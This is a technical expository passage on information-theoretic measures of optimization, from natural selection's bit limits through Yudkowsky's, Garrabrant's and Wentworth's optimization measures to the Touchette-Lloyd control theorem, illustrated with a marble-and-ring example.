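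Part of the disagreement is over what to count. MacKay would count 40 new good sites in the first generation. But the share of good sites has risen only from 50% to 50.4%, and the KL divergence from the starting population, summed over all 10,000 sites, is about 0.46 bits. That is within the 1-bit limit, but later generations exceed it. After ten generations the share is about 53% and the divergence is 26 bits, when halving without recombination could have added at most 10. Recombination makes this possible by producing types that neither parent had, so a type's share can more than double. Worden's measure would capture little of this gain, because it measures how much the spread of traits narrows, and in MacKay's population it is mostly the average that changes.

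Worden also considers it absurd to add up the effects of genes on fitness. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails, so he argues that fitness is at least a product. Multiplication alone does not weaken MacKay's argument, because the cull depends only on how genomes rank. If each good site multiplies fitness by the same factor, the ranking is the same as for a sum. Worden's better argument is that the parts of a complex organ must fit together. When the effect of a change depends on the rest of the genome, mixing two good genomes may produce a bad one.

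*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes two extremes of interaction between sites in a genome of 5 million sites. If sites do not interact, the population eventually reaches the best possible genome, which differs from a random starting sequence at about three quarters of its sites. If every site affects the value of every other, the population stops after about 17 improvements, at a genome that no single change can improve.

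### A bound that allows for chance

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a limit on the information selection can add per generation, which holds with or without sex and for any pattern of fitness. The paper defines this information as the KL divergence between the distribution of results from many imagined reruns of evolution with selection and the distribution from many without it. If selection always produces the same nucleotides at n sites that would otherwise be random, it has added 2n bits.

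Their cost of selection, C, is the same as D at the start of this section: the number of bits by which selection biases the choice of parents. The theorem states that

gain in information per generation ≤ kN⟨C⟩

where N is the population size, ⟨C⟩ is the average cost, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The factor kN appears because each parent is a separate random draw.

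The proof breaks down the divergence between whole evolutionary histories in two ways. Forwards in time, it equals the initial information plus at most kN⟨C⟩ per generation. Backwards in time, it equals the final information plus a term for selection's effect on the route the population took to its final state. That term cannot be negative, so the information gained cannot exceed the sum of kN⟨C⟩ over all generations.

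The theorem allows N times as many bits per unit of cost as the early limits did, but only weak selection comes close to that. In an asexual population of 100, a new gene in a single copy has a 1% chance of taking over by drift. If selection lets only its carrier reproduce, the gene takes over at once, which adds log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. C is also 6.6, so the gain is 1 bit per unit of cost, while the theorem allows up to 100. Most of the cost comes from forcing the takeover to happen in one generation, which drift would hardly ever do. Very weak selection barely changes how the gene spreads when it does take over, and can gain almost 100 bits per unit of cost. Hledík and colleagues trace the tighter limits of Kimura and Worden to models that leave out chance, in which selection is as inefficient as in the one-generation takeover.

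For humans, they consider an effective population size of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03. With k = 2, the ceiling is 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's estimate. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify a tenth of the genome completely. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some may have reversed earlier gains.

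Maintaining information also has a cost, because mutation erodes it. Hledík and colleagues have no general bound for maintenance, but they calculate results for particular models. If μ is the mutation rate per site, strong selection maintains about ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost, and weak selection up to N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)). They simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, a trait equal to the number of good sites, and free recombination. Selection maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per site, at a cost of 0.0012 per generation. This is about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, compared with about 1,400 for strong selection at the same mutation rate. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at any given cost.

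Counting the sites under selection is therefore a poor way to measure how much information a genome holds. In the human genome, at least 7% of sites are under selection against changes, which comes to about 49 megabytes at 2 bits a site. Such a count misses sites under very weak selection, and Peck and Waxman show that it can also be far too high. In their example, a population is stuck after 17 improvements, and any change at any of the 5 million sites does harm. The method gives 10 million bits for this sequence, although it is almost entirely random. Their alternative, reproductive information, assumes an observer who knows how fit every possible type would be. It measures how much the observer's uncertainty about an organism's type falls when the observer also takes natural selection into account.

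### What a bit is worth to a population

For a theory of optimization, the most useful result of this work is a limit on how many bits each unit of selection can add, though it does not measure what the bits do. By Worden's count, making one eye colour universal in a species adds as much information as making resistance to a deadly disease universal, if both traits started out evenly split.

Growth gives one way to value information. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (2015) defines the value of a piece of information as a population's growth rate with it minus its growth rate without it. In *The fitness value of information* (2010), Matina Donaldson-Matasci, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann show that, for a cue about the environment, this value is at most the mutual information between the cue and the environment. (Controllers are subject to a similar limit.)

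Suppose a plant's seeds must each commit to a wet-year or a dry-year form before the season starts, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A seed of the right form leaves 4 seeds, and one of the wrong form leaves none. Without a cue about the coming year, the best strategy is to make half the seeds of each form, which doubles the population every year. If every seed had the same form, the population would go extinct the first year that form was wrong.

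Suppose a cue, such as the weather in early spring, predicts the year correctly nine times in ten. It shares 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits with the environment. The best strategy is for 90% of the seeds to follow the cue and 10% to go against it. The population then grows by a factor of 3.6 when the cue is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The long-run rate is 0.9 × log₂ 3.6 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.4 = 1.53 doublings a year, so the cue adds 0.53 doublings a year, which equals its mutual information with the environment.

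In the general proof, let W(e,c) be the growth factor in environment e of a population that responds to cue c in the best way. A population that cannot see the cue can still mix those responses in proportion to how often each cue occurs, and then grows by a factor of W̄(e) = Σ p(c)W(e,c). The cue's advantage over this mixture is log₂(W(e,c)/W̄(e)). Let q(c|e) = p(c)W(e,c)/W̄(e), which is a probability distribution because it sums to 1 over the cues. The advantage is then log₂(q(c|e)/p(c)). Its long-run average is at most the mutual information between cue and environment, which it reaches when q(c|e) equals the true p(c|e). The best strategy without the cue grows at least as fast as the mixture, so the cue's value cannot exceed the mutual information either.

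The same cue can add much less when mistakes do little harm. If seeds of the wrong form leave 3 seeds instead of none, it adds only 0.15 doublings a year. The value of an extra bit can also depend on how many bits the population already has. In the model in *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025), fitness always rises with information, but each further gain raises it by less.

Even when the cue is worth its full mutual information, the number of bits doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the right form left 400 seeds instead of 4, and the wrong form still left none, the cue would still add 0.53 doublings a year, even though the population's yearly growth factor would be a hundred times as large.

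## Ranking outcomes: optimization power and attempts to improve it

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses the formula for functional information, with the optimizer's preferences in place of a function:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the probability under the baseline. A result that would take about a million random tries to match scores log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. The logarithm is a practical necessity. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

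Yudkowsky also interprets the score as how surprising so good a result would be if there were no optimizer, so a high score is evidence that there is one. A commenter on the post pointed out a gap in this reasoning that is also a well-known problem with p-values. Weighing the evidence also requires knowing how likely the result would be if there were an optimizer. For example, if any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

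To guard against naming a goal after the fact, Yudkowsky counts the bits needed to describe it. If 30 coin flips give a patternless string, someone could suppose that a mind wanted exactly that string, but describing that goal takes as many bits as describing the flips. Assuming such a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description, for example by helping to predict later events.

### Scores on the ring

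The perfect agent scores 4 bits, the same as the functional information of a marble in slot 0. For an agent whose results vary, we can average the scores of its outcomes. If only slot 0 counts, an agent that reaches it half the time averages 2 bits, because it scores 4 bits when it reaches the slot and 0 when it misses.

The random agent hits slot 0 one time in sixteen, so it averages 0.25 bits. Its average is higher if the ordering ranks all sixteen slots without ties. The best slot then scores 4 bits, the second 3, the third 2.4, and so on down to 0 for the worst, which gives an average of about 1.23 bits. As the number of outcomes grows, this average approaches 1.44 bits. So an agent that does nothing useful gets a positive average score, and only an agent that always gets the worst outcome averages zero.

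The researcher Alex Altair noticed the same thing and, in the draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023), compared the score to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points. Altair prefers to subtract the starting state's score from the final state's. The random agent then averages zero, and the perfect agent averages 3.75 bits, since it gets no credit when the marble starts in slot 0.

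This still gives the agent credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. The magnet under slot 0, for example, would raise the marble's score by 3.75 bits on average without any agent. Altair's *The optimization toolbox* (2023) therefore subtracts the average gain over a chosen set of starting states, which can represent what the system does by default. After this subtraction, even the perfect agent would score zero on average with the magnet in place.

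These corrections work on averages, so a single lucky game can still score well. When the utility function and the likely consequences of each plan are known, Yudkowsky suggests measuring how rare it is for a plan to have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. On the ring, a plan specifies a shift for each of the sixteen starting slots, so there are 16¹⁶, or 2⁶⁴, possible plans. Only one of them always succeeds, which gives the perfect agent 64 bits. A plan that uses the same shift every time gets about 0.6 bits, even when it succeeds in a particular game. The perfect agent's behaviour therefore scores 4 bits if one counts outcomes and 64 bits if one counts plans.

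### Choosing the baseline

The simplest version of the measure counts outcomes, so its result depends on how the observer divides the possibilities into outcomes. If the observer also records which way up the marble lands, but only when it misses slot 0, there are 31 possible records instead of 16, and a hit scores 4.95 bits instead of 4. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gave a more extreme example. If the list also includes a huge number of outcomes that violate the laws of physics, all ranked below the ordinary ones, then anything that actually happens scores as highly optimized.

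Probabilities solve both problems. Splitting an outcome in two also splits its probability, and impossible outcomes contribute nothing. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and it is often unclear what "without the optimizer" means. Altair's *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) lists several readings. It could mean that the optimizer's matter is missing, that the matter is present but inactive, or that the optimizer never existed.

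One commenter there proposed using a baseline in which random noise replaces the optimizer's output. For an AI that acts only through a network connection, every possible signal would be equally likely in the baseline. This separates skill from physical strength. A paralysed person would not score lower for being unable to raise an arm, because random signals from the brain would not raise it either.

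Altair replied that forest fires and natural selection have no clear output channel to fill with noise. Noise can also be destructive. A car that receives random control signals lurches about and hits things, so a parked car that receives no signals looks like a fairly good optimizer of road safety by comparison.

Abram Demski raises a deeper problem, which is that constructing the baseline requires having already identified the agent. His argument, quoted in the comments on *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), uses an example from Yudkowsky, whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he expects to arrive whichever way they turn. The obvious baseline is a driver who turns at random. To construct it, Yudkowsky has to forget that his friend is competent while keeping everything else he knows,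 so he must already have identified his friend as the agent. Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that the score seems to depend on ignorance. Someone who knows exactly how an agent works isn't surprised by what it achieves, so a score based on surprise should vanish as they learn more. Altair replied that the relevant surprise is what one would feel *if there were no optimizer*. Knowing that an optimizer exists, and how it works, doesn't change that.

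Another reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would be tidy with probability 1/2,048 without the robot, tidying it counts as 11 bits of optimization. The number rises as we become more certain that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy. Anyone who distrusts counterfactuals can test this by preparing the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without.

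This seems like a good answer to Baker, at least for robots and rooms. It helps less with natural selection or a large company, where nobody can run the version without the optimizer and people could reasonably disagree about what that version would be.

### Easy tasks and small gains

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that pressing a button that produces the best possible world scores vastly more than pressing one that produces a taco, although the two buttons are equally easy to press. The measure doesn't account for how the agent got the result. The commenter added that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score depends heavily on the surroundings.

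The score depends largely on the baseline. If the baseline is a person who presses one of the buttons at random, the best possible world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The enormous score applies only if the baseline is a world in which nobody presses anything. The 1 bit measures the choice between the buttons, while the enormous score also includes whatever machinery is behind them. Someone deciding whether to leave the buttons unguarded would want to know about that machinery.

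Changing the baseline does not make the measure account for computational difficulty. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) compares finding the number that gives a certain total when added to another number with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. If each puzzle has one solution among 2³⁰ candidates, solving either scores 30 bits. But the first takes a single subtraction, while no known method quickly solves every puzzle of the second kind.

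Yudkowsky had answered a similar complaint in 2008 by saying that he was not trying to measure effort, which depends on who is searching. A problem that is easy for one mind may be too hard for another. This is reasonable, but it means that we can't use the score to judge how sophisticated an optimizer is.

Other critics complained that the measure ignores time, so that a system that simply tried every possibility would get a perfect score. Armstrong replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline. A machine that is still searching when time runs out scores zero because it has achieved nothing. An algorithm on its own therefore has no optimization power, just as an engine design has no top speed until someone puts it in a car.

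Armstrong's own objection was that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly more valuable. He thought such an AI was "not one to fear". Several people replied that the measure should behave this way. Suppose solutions have values from 0 to 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. In their view, the AI is as capable as its score suggests, but the problem leaves little room for improvement.

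That is a fair defence of the score as a measure of capability. But Armstrong was interested in how much an AI could change, and his objection stands for that purpose. The objection also applies in reverse, because a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in value. If slot 1 pays £1, slot 0 pays £1 million and the other slots pay nothing, then reaching slot 1 scores 3 bits and reaching slot 0 scores 4, so the last bit is worth £999,999.

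### From an ordering to a utility function

An ordering of outcomes also can't always settle which agent did better when results are uncertain. Suppose one agent gets the best outcome half the time and the third-best the other half, while another always gets the second-best. The ordering alone isn't enough to compare them. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that comparing such agents requires putting values on the outcomes, and that the bits themselves can be used as the values. On the ring, with all the slots ranked, the first agent averages 3.2 bits and the second 3.

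Averaging bits treats each halving of the baseline probability as equally valuable, which the ordering doesn't imply. The average is already an expected utility, where an outcome's utility is its rarity. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes that the ordering approach turns into ordinary reward maximization as soon as there is any randomness, and that it probably adds little.

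In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair defends orderings by separating optimization from agency. An agent needs a utility function to choose between gambles. Natural selection doesn't make such choices, and whether it counts as an optimizer depends only on whether states move up the ordering. This position is coherent, but it doesn't help someone who has a utility function and wants the measure to reflect it.

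Yudkowsky's average can be higher for an agent with lower expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An agent that always gets 3 scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. An agent that gets 0 or 4 with equal probability averages 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is 2 instead of 3.

Utilities have an arbitrary scale and zero point, which causes problems for measures that use them. Altair's 2012 proposal takes the rate at which expected utility grows and divides it by the current expected utility, so a constant score means exponential growth. The score depends on where zero is. If slot 0 is worth 1 and the other slots 0, the perfect agent raises expected utility from 1/16 to 1, a gain of 1,500%. Adding 100 to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but reduces the gain to less than 1%. Altair suggested that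 the state in which an optimizer has no resources might be a natural zero. John Wentworth's translation of expected utility into bits has a similar problem with scale, because doubling every utility doubles the bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's measure uses the share of the baseline *probability* that lies in outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The new version uses the share of the baseline *expected utility* that comes from those outcomes:

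OP(x) = −log₂ ( Σ p(y)[u(y) − u(worst)] over all y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)[u(y) − u(worst)] over all y )

Neither the scale nor the zero point affects this. On the ring, let a slot's utility be 8 minus its distance from slot 0, so slot 0 has utility 8 and slot 8 has utility 0. The baseline's expected utility is 4. Slot 0 contributes 8/16 = 0.5, which is one eighth of the total, so the perfect agent scores 3 bits.

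Adding a disaster worth −1,000 raises the score to 3.99 bits, even if the disaster has no chance of happening with or without the agent. Measured from the disaster, slot 0 is worth 1,008 and the average slot is worth 1,004, so the differences between the slots hardly matter. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say the score becomes arbitrarily low, but by their formula it approaches Yudkowsky's original score, 4 bits here, as the disaster gets worse. Either way, an event that never happens can undo the formula's correction to Yudkowsky's score. The formula also has trouble with simple goals. If slot 0 is worth 1 and every other slot is worth 0, all the baseline's expected utility comes from slot 0, so the perfect agent scores 0 bits.

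### Six requirements and what they imply

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stopped trying formulas one at a time and wrote down what they wanted. The score should depend on the baseline distribution, the distribution that the agent brings about, and the utility function. They set six formal requirements:

1. Small changes in any of the three inputs make only small changes in the score.
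2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as in the baseline.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. The score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two ways of acting, its score is halfway between theirs. (The authors call this convex-linearity.)

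Yudkowsky's average satisfies 2, 3 and 6. It fails 4, as the random agent shows, and 5, as in the coin-toss example. It also fails 1. If slot 1 is worth very slightly less than slot 0, reaching slot 0 scores 4 bits, but the score drops suddenly to 3 when the two become equal.

There was a seventh, informal requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to get from expected utility itself. The authors proved that the six formal requirements leave almost no room for that. Any score that satisfies them all has the form

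OP = a × (expected utility with the agent − expected utility in the baseline)

where the positive factor *a* may depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on what the agent did.

The proof starts from requirement 6. Any distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so its score is the average of the scores v(x) that its outcomes x would get if they were certain. Since v gives a number to every outcome, it is itself a utility function, and it remains to show that v is a rescaled version of u.

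Suppose outcome y lies 30% of the way from the worst outcome to the best according to u. Getting y for certain then has the same expected utility as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. The two must also have the same score. If the gamble scored higher, for example, a very slight reduction in its chance of the best outcome would leave it with a lower expected utility than y but still a higher score, violating requirement 5. So y also lies 30% of the way from worst to best according to v. The same argument applies to every outcome, so v = a·u + b for some positive *a*. Requirement 4 makes the baseline's average of v zero, which fixes b and gives the formula above.

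(The requirements only make sense if some outcomes are better than others. Shrinking every utility towards zero never changes the score, by requirement 2, but at zero all outcomes are equally good and requirement 4 makes the score zero. Requirement 1 would then force every score to be zero. One therefore has to exclude utility functions that are indifferent between all outcomes.)

For agents with the same task and baseline, such a score gives no more information than expected utility. The choice of *a* matters only for comparisons between tasks, though the authors allow that a subtle choice might still be interesting. The simplest safe choice is to divide the gain by the difference between the best and worst utilities, but counting an impossible disaster as the worst outcome would again distort the result.

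A commenter on their earlier post had suggested two alternatives. The first divides the gain by the standard deviation of utility in the baseline. With slot 0 worth 1 and the other slots 0, the perfect agent scores 3.87 and the half-time agent 1.81. The second divides the gain by the largest possible gain, which gives the agents scores of 1 and 0.47. The standard deviation has the advantage of being unaffected by outcomes that have no chance of happening in the baseline. Dividing by it fails if the baseline outcome is certain, because the standard deviation is then zero.

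Requirements 4 and 5 are also open to question. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* describes someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so it must score higher, although the robbery is surely harder to pull off. The authors replied that one might want to give credit only for useful optimization. Someone who prefers to measure difficulty would reject requirement 5, and the proposition would then no longer apply.

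### Garrabrant's measure of least disturbance

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that keeps the first five requirements and drops the sixth. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel explain it in terms of disturbance, meaning how far an agent moves the world from the baseline, whether or not the change is any use. The score is the least disturbance that could achieve an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, this is

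OP = min D(p′‖p), over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least the agent's

where p is the baseline. The post writes the divergence the other way round, with the baseline first. That would make the perfect agent's score infinite, because its outcomes leave out fifteen slots that the baseline includes.

Consider the agent that reaches slot 0 half the time, and suppose only slot 0 counts. The least disturbing way to do as well is to put probability 1/2 on slot 0 and spread the rest evenly, with 1/30 on each of the other slots. The divergence from the baseline is

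½ log₂(½ ÷ 1/16) + ½ log₂(1/30 ÷ 1/16) = 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05 bits

Yudkowsky's average for this agent is 2 bits. The difference comes almost entirely from the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a game will end in a hit. The perfect agent leaves no such uncertainty and scores 4 bits on both measures. The random agent matches the baseline and scores zero.

Disturbance beyond the minimum does not raise the score. Suppose an agent puts the marble in slot 0 half the time and in slot 7 the other half. It has moved the world 3 bits from the baseline, but its score is still 1.05 because slot 7 is no better than any other miss.

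If an agent makes things worse, its score is negative. The size of the score is the least disturbance needed to turn the agent's distribution into one as good as the baseline. With the two distributions in the same order as in the post, an agent that always avoids slot 0 scores about −0.09 bits. This is close to zero because the agent has removed only a one-in-sixteen chance of landing in slot 0.

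Garrabrant's measure violates requirement 6. If a coin decides whether the perfect agent or the random agent plays, the mixture should score 2, the average of their scores of 4 and 0, but it scores 1.17. As a result, no set of scores for individual outcomes can average out to Garrabrant's score. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having a notion of entropy without a notion of the information in a single event. Losing the scores for single outcomes may be tolerable, since they allow a random agent to get 4 bits by luck.

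A more awkward consequence is that the score depends on how much of the world the utility function covers, even when the agent affects only a small part of it. Suppose there are two rings, and the utility is the number of marbles that end up in slot 0. An agent that plays perfectly on one ring and leaves the other alone has an expected utility of 1 + 1/16. The least disturbing way to match that is to improve both rings moderately, giving each marble a 53% chance of reaching slot 0, which takes 2.34 bits. The agent scored 4 bits on one ring, so it loses almost half its score when we add a ring that it never touches. Yudkowsky's average also falls, but only to about 3.4 bits. With 100 rings, the agent would score about 0.1 bits on the first measure.

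MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel did not consider this case, but they thought the most promising next step was to find requirements for a series of optimization events, as Shannon did for information. They had no plans to continue the work, and no direct sequel to Garrabrant's measure seems to have appeared.

Some later work treats the strength of optimization as an input to a model. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an optimizer with power k. At k = 0 it leaves the baseline unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of its target never falls, and in the limit the optimizer almost always reaches states close to the best possible. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the corresponding parameter controls how far an agent can depart from a baseline of policies chosen without information about the true reward.

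One of Cross and colleagues' examples, the Boltzmann optimizer, is closely related to Garrabrant's measure, although they don't mention it. This optimizer multiplies the baseline probability of each state by e^(k × value) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The distributions it produces are exactly the ones that reach a given expected value with the least KL divergence from the baseline. On the ring, with slot 0 worth 1 and the rest worth 0, it reaches slot 0 half the time when k = ln 15 (about 2.7), and Garrabrant's score is then 1.05 bits.

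k and Garrabrant's score are not interchangeable. If every value doubles, the Boltzmann optimizer produces the same distribution with half the k, while Garrabrant's score stays at 1.05 bits. The definition also allows an optimizer that goes straight to the best state for any k above zero, so two optimizers with the same k can behave very differently. How much a limit on k restricts a system therefore depends on the kind of optimizer and how its values are scaled.

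## Changing the distribution of outcomes, and the information this takes

Garrabrant's measure is the least disturbance that would achieve as much as the agent did. John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, counts the whole disturbance, whether or not it achieves anything. Wentworth's bits of optimization are the KL divergence of the outcomes with the optimizer from the outcomes without it:

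bits of optimization = D(P‖Q)

where P is the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer and Q is the baseline.

Wentworth's illustration also uses a marble and sixteen slots. Someone turns the box of slots on its side and shakes it, leaving the marble equally likely to be in any of the four slots along the bottom. The number of possible slots has halved twice, from sixteen to four, which is 2 bits of optimization. On the ring, the perfect agent scores 4 bits and the random agent scores 0.

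The formula needs no ordering of outcomes and no utility function, which appeals to people who want to limit a system's effects without knowing its goals. But an agent that always puts the marble in slot 7 also scores 4 bits. An agent that only keeps the marble out of slot 0 scores 0.09 bits, even if everyone wants it there.

As with any KL divergence, the score is finite only if the baseline gives nonzero probability to every outcome that can occur with the agent. If the marble would certainly have stayed in slot 3 without the agent, then moving it scores infinitely many bits.

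### A utility function as a code

Wentworth also found a way to express preferences in bits. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) starts from the fact that an efficient code gives short descriptions to common things. Morse code, for instance, uses a single dot for E and four symbols for Q. The best code for a distribution R spends log₂(1/R(x)) bits on outcome x. If the outcomes actually follow some other distribution P, the average description takes

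Σ P(x) log₂ (1/R(x)) bits

In this account, optimizing means changing the world so that its average description under a fixed code gets shorter. Building a house counts as optimization if the code gives short descriptions to finished houses and long ones to piles of lumber.

Any utility function u corresponds to such a code. Let

R(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

where α is any positive number and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Describing x then takes log₂ Z − αu(x) bits, so the average description takes log₂ Z − α × (expected utility). Z and α are fixed, so anything that raises expected utility shortens the average description, and the reverse is also true.

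The difficulty is that α can be any positive number. Suppose slot 0 is worth 1 and the other slots 0. With α = 1, the perfect agent shortens the average description from 4.03 bits to 3.09, a saving of 0.94 bits. With α = 4 the saving is 3.75 bits, and with α = 100 it is 93.75 bits, although the agent's preferences and behaviour are the same throughout. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling α. The saving is α times the gain in expected utility, so its scale is as arbitrary as that of utility.

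One commenter objected that satisfying a preference may barely compress the world. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the state of the world, and someone dislikes a random quarter of the possible states. Specifying one of the other states takes 99.58 bits, so avoiding the disliked states saves only 0.42 bits, however strongly the person feels about them. Wentworth thought the measure should behave this way, because a target that includes three quarters of all states is easy to hit. Wentworth added that a change in utility is large or small only relative to other changes in the same utility function, whereas an amount of compression is meaningful without such a comparison.

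This is a good defence of divergence from a baseline, which is 0.42 bits here whatever numbers the person attaches to the states. It doesn't apply to the description length, because the saving depends on α.

The same commenter imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall of 100 cubbyholes, ten by ten. If the rocks are identical, a full bottom row and a full top row are each one of 1.7 × 10¹³ possible arrangements, so each counts as about 44 bits, but filling the top row takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy matters because people could use it for something else, so the extra energy used would appear in a description of the wider world. That is reasonable, but it means a count of bits for the rocks alone leaves out the energy needed to move them.

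Wentworth's main use for the equivalence is to split the average description length into two parts:

average length = H(P) + D(P‖R)

An agent can therefore shorten the description by making the outcome more predictable or by making the distribution of outcomes more like R. On the ring with α = 4, the baseline's 4.70 bits consist of 4 bits of entropy and 0.70 bits of divergence, while the perfect agent's 0.95 bits are all divergence. The perfect agent's distribution is slightly less like R than the baseline's, so the whole improvement comes from removing entropy. An agent that cannot change the entropy can only reduce the divergence, so for it, maximizing utility means making the distribution of outcomes as much like R as possible.

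The order of the two distributions matters here too. Suppose one action leads to the slightly better of two states 99% of the time, and another leads to it half the time. R gives the two states almost equal probability, because one is only slightly better. Describing the agent's outcomes in R's code correctly ranks the first action higher. If we instead describe samples from R in a code designed for the agent's outcomes, this takes about 3.3 bits for the first action and 1 bit for the second, so the worse action looks better.

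If a utility function has no upper limit, such as one that counts paperclips, Z can be infinite. Wentworth handles this by comparing lengths instead of adding them up. Every outcome takes infinitely many bits, but one may still take three fewer than another. A commenter pointed out that neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference contains the same average length, plus a term for the information an agent expects to gain.

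### Losing bits over a distance

An optimizer usually affects its target through a chain of causes, starting with something nearby that it acts on directly. Wentworth proved that the number of bits, measured as divergence from the baseline, can never grow along such a chain. The proof assumes that every link works the same way with and without the optimizer, so only the optimizer's direct output has a different source.

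Let M be one variable in the chain and N the next. We can break down the divergence of the pair in two ways:

D(M,N) = D(M) + D(N|M)

D(M,N) = D(N) + D(M|N)

where D(N|M) is the average divergence left in N once M is known. That term is zero, because N responds to M in the same way in both cases. D(M|N) cannot be negative. So D(N) is at most D(M), a result that information theorists call the data-processing inequality.

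Suppose a display shows only whether the marble is in slots 0 to 7 or slots 8 to 15. With the perfect agent it always shows the first half, while in the baseline each half is equally likely, so the agent's 4 bits at the marble become 1 bit at the display. The other 3 bits are the D(M|N) term in the proof. When the display shows the first half, the baseline marble could be in any of eight slots but the agent's marble is always in slot 0, so D(M|N) is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the display also shows the wrong half one time in ten, only 0.53 bits remain at the display, and nothing that depends only on the display can raise that number.

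The limit can be so high that it rules out only extremely improbable outcomes. One commenter's example is a multiplayer game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second, or 36 million in an hour. A player wants every character in the game to die at the same moment. Making an event certain takes log₂(1/p) bits if its baseline probability is p. So if random inputs would cause this event with a probability below 2 to the power −36,000,000, even a perfect player can't make it certain within an hour.

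A reader raised a more worrying case, in which someone sends a few lines of code to a remote server and starts a superintelligent AI that rearranges the world. A hundred characters of 8 bits each are only 800 bits, so by the theorem everything that follows is at most 800 bits of optimization. Someone replied that this was correct, but that the sender would need more bits to choose the AI's goal.

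The number is correct for a baseline in which the server receives random characters, since these would start the same AI with a probability of at least 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. But it doesn't indicate how much the world changes, so the theorem is of limited use for keeping a system's influence within approved routes.

The assumption about the links is also easy to violate. On the ring, the perfect agent and the random agent each use every shift equally often, so the divergence at the shift is 0 bits. The divergence at the marble's final slot is 4 bits. It can increase because the link from shift to final slot differs between the two agents. After a shift of 3, the perfect agent's marble is always in slot 0, while the random agent's could be in any slot.

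The chain therefore has to begin with the starting slot and the shift together. The perfect agent uses 16 of the 256 possible pairs, which is a divergence of log₂(256/16) = 4 bits, and none of it is lost on the way to the marble. These 4 bits are also the mutual information between the starting slot and the shift. (The limit for the video game survives this complication. With random inputs as the baseline, each input can add at most 1 bit, whether or not the player watches the screen.)

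### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

The perfect agent needed 4 bits of information about the marble to remove 4 bits of uncertainty about where it ends up. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a general limit of this kind. Let X be the initial state of a system, A the agent's action and Y the final state. Then

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

B is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of information about the system therefore lets the agent remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind action can remove.

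The proof in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), rests on one observation. Consider only the cases in which a sighted agent takes a particular action a. In those cases the system starts from the distribution P(x|a), and the result is the same as if a blind agent that always takes action a had started from that distribution. The fall in entropy is therefore at most B:

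H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ B

This holds for every action, so it also holds on average, which gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the result, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), and therefore

H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B

Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information.

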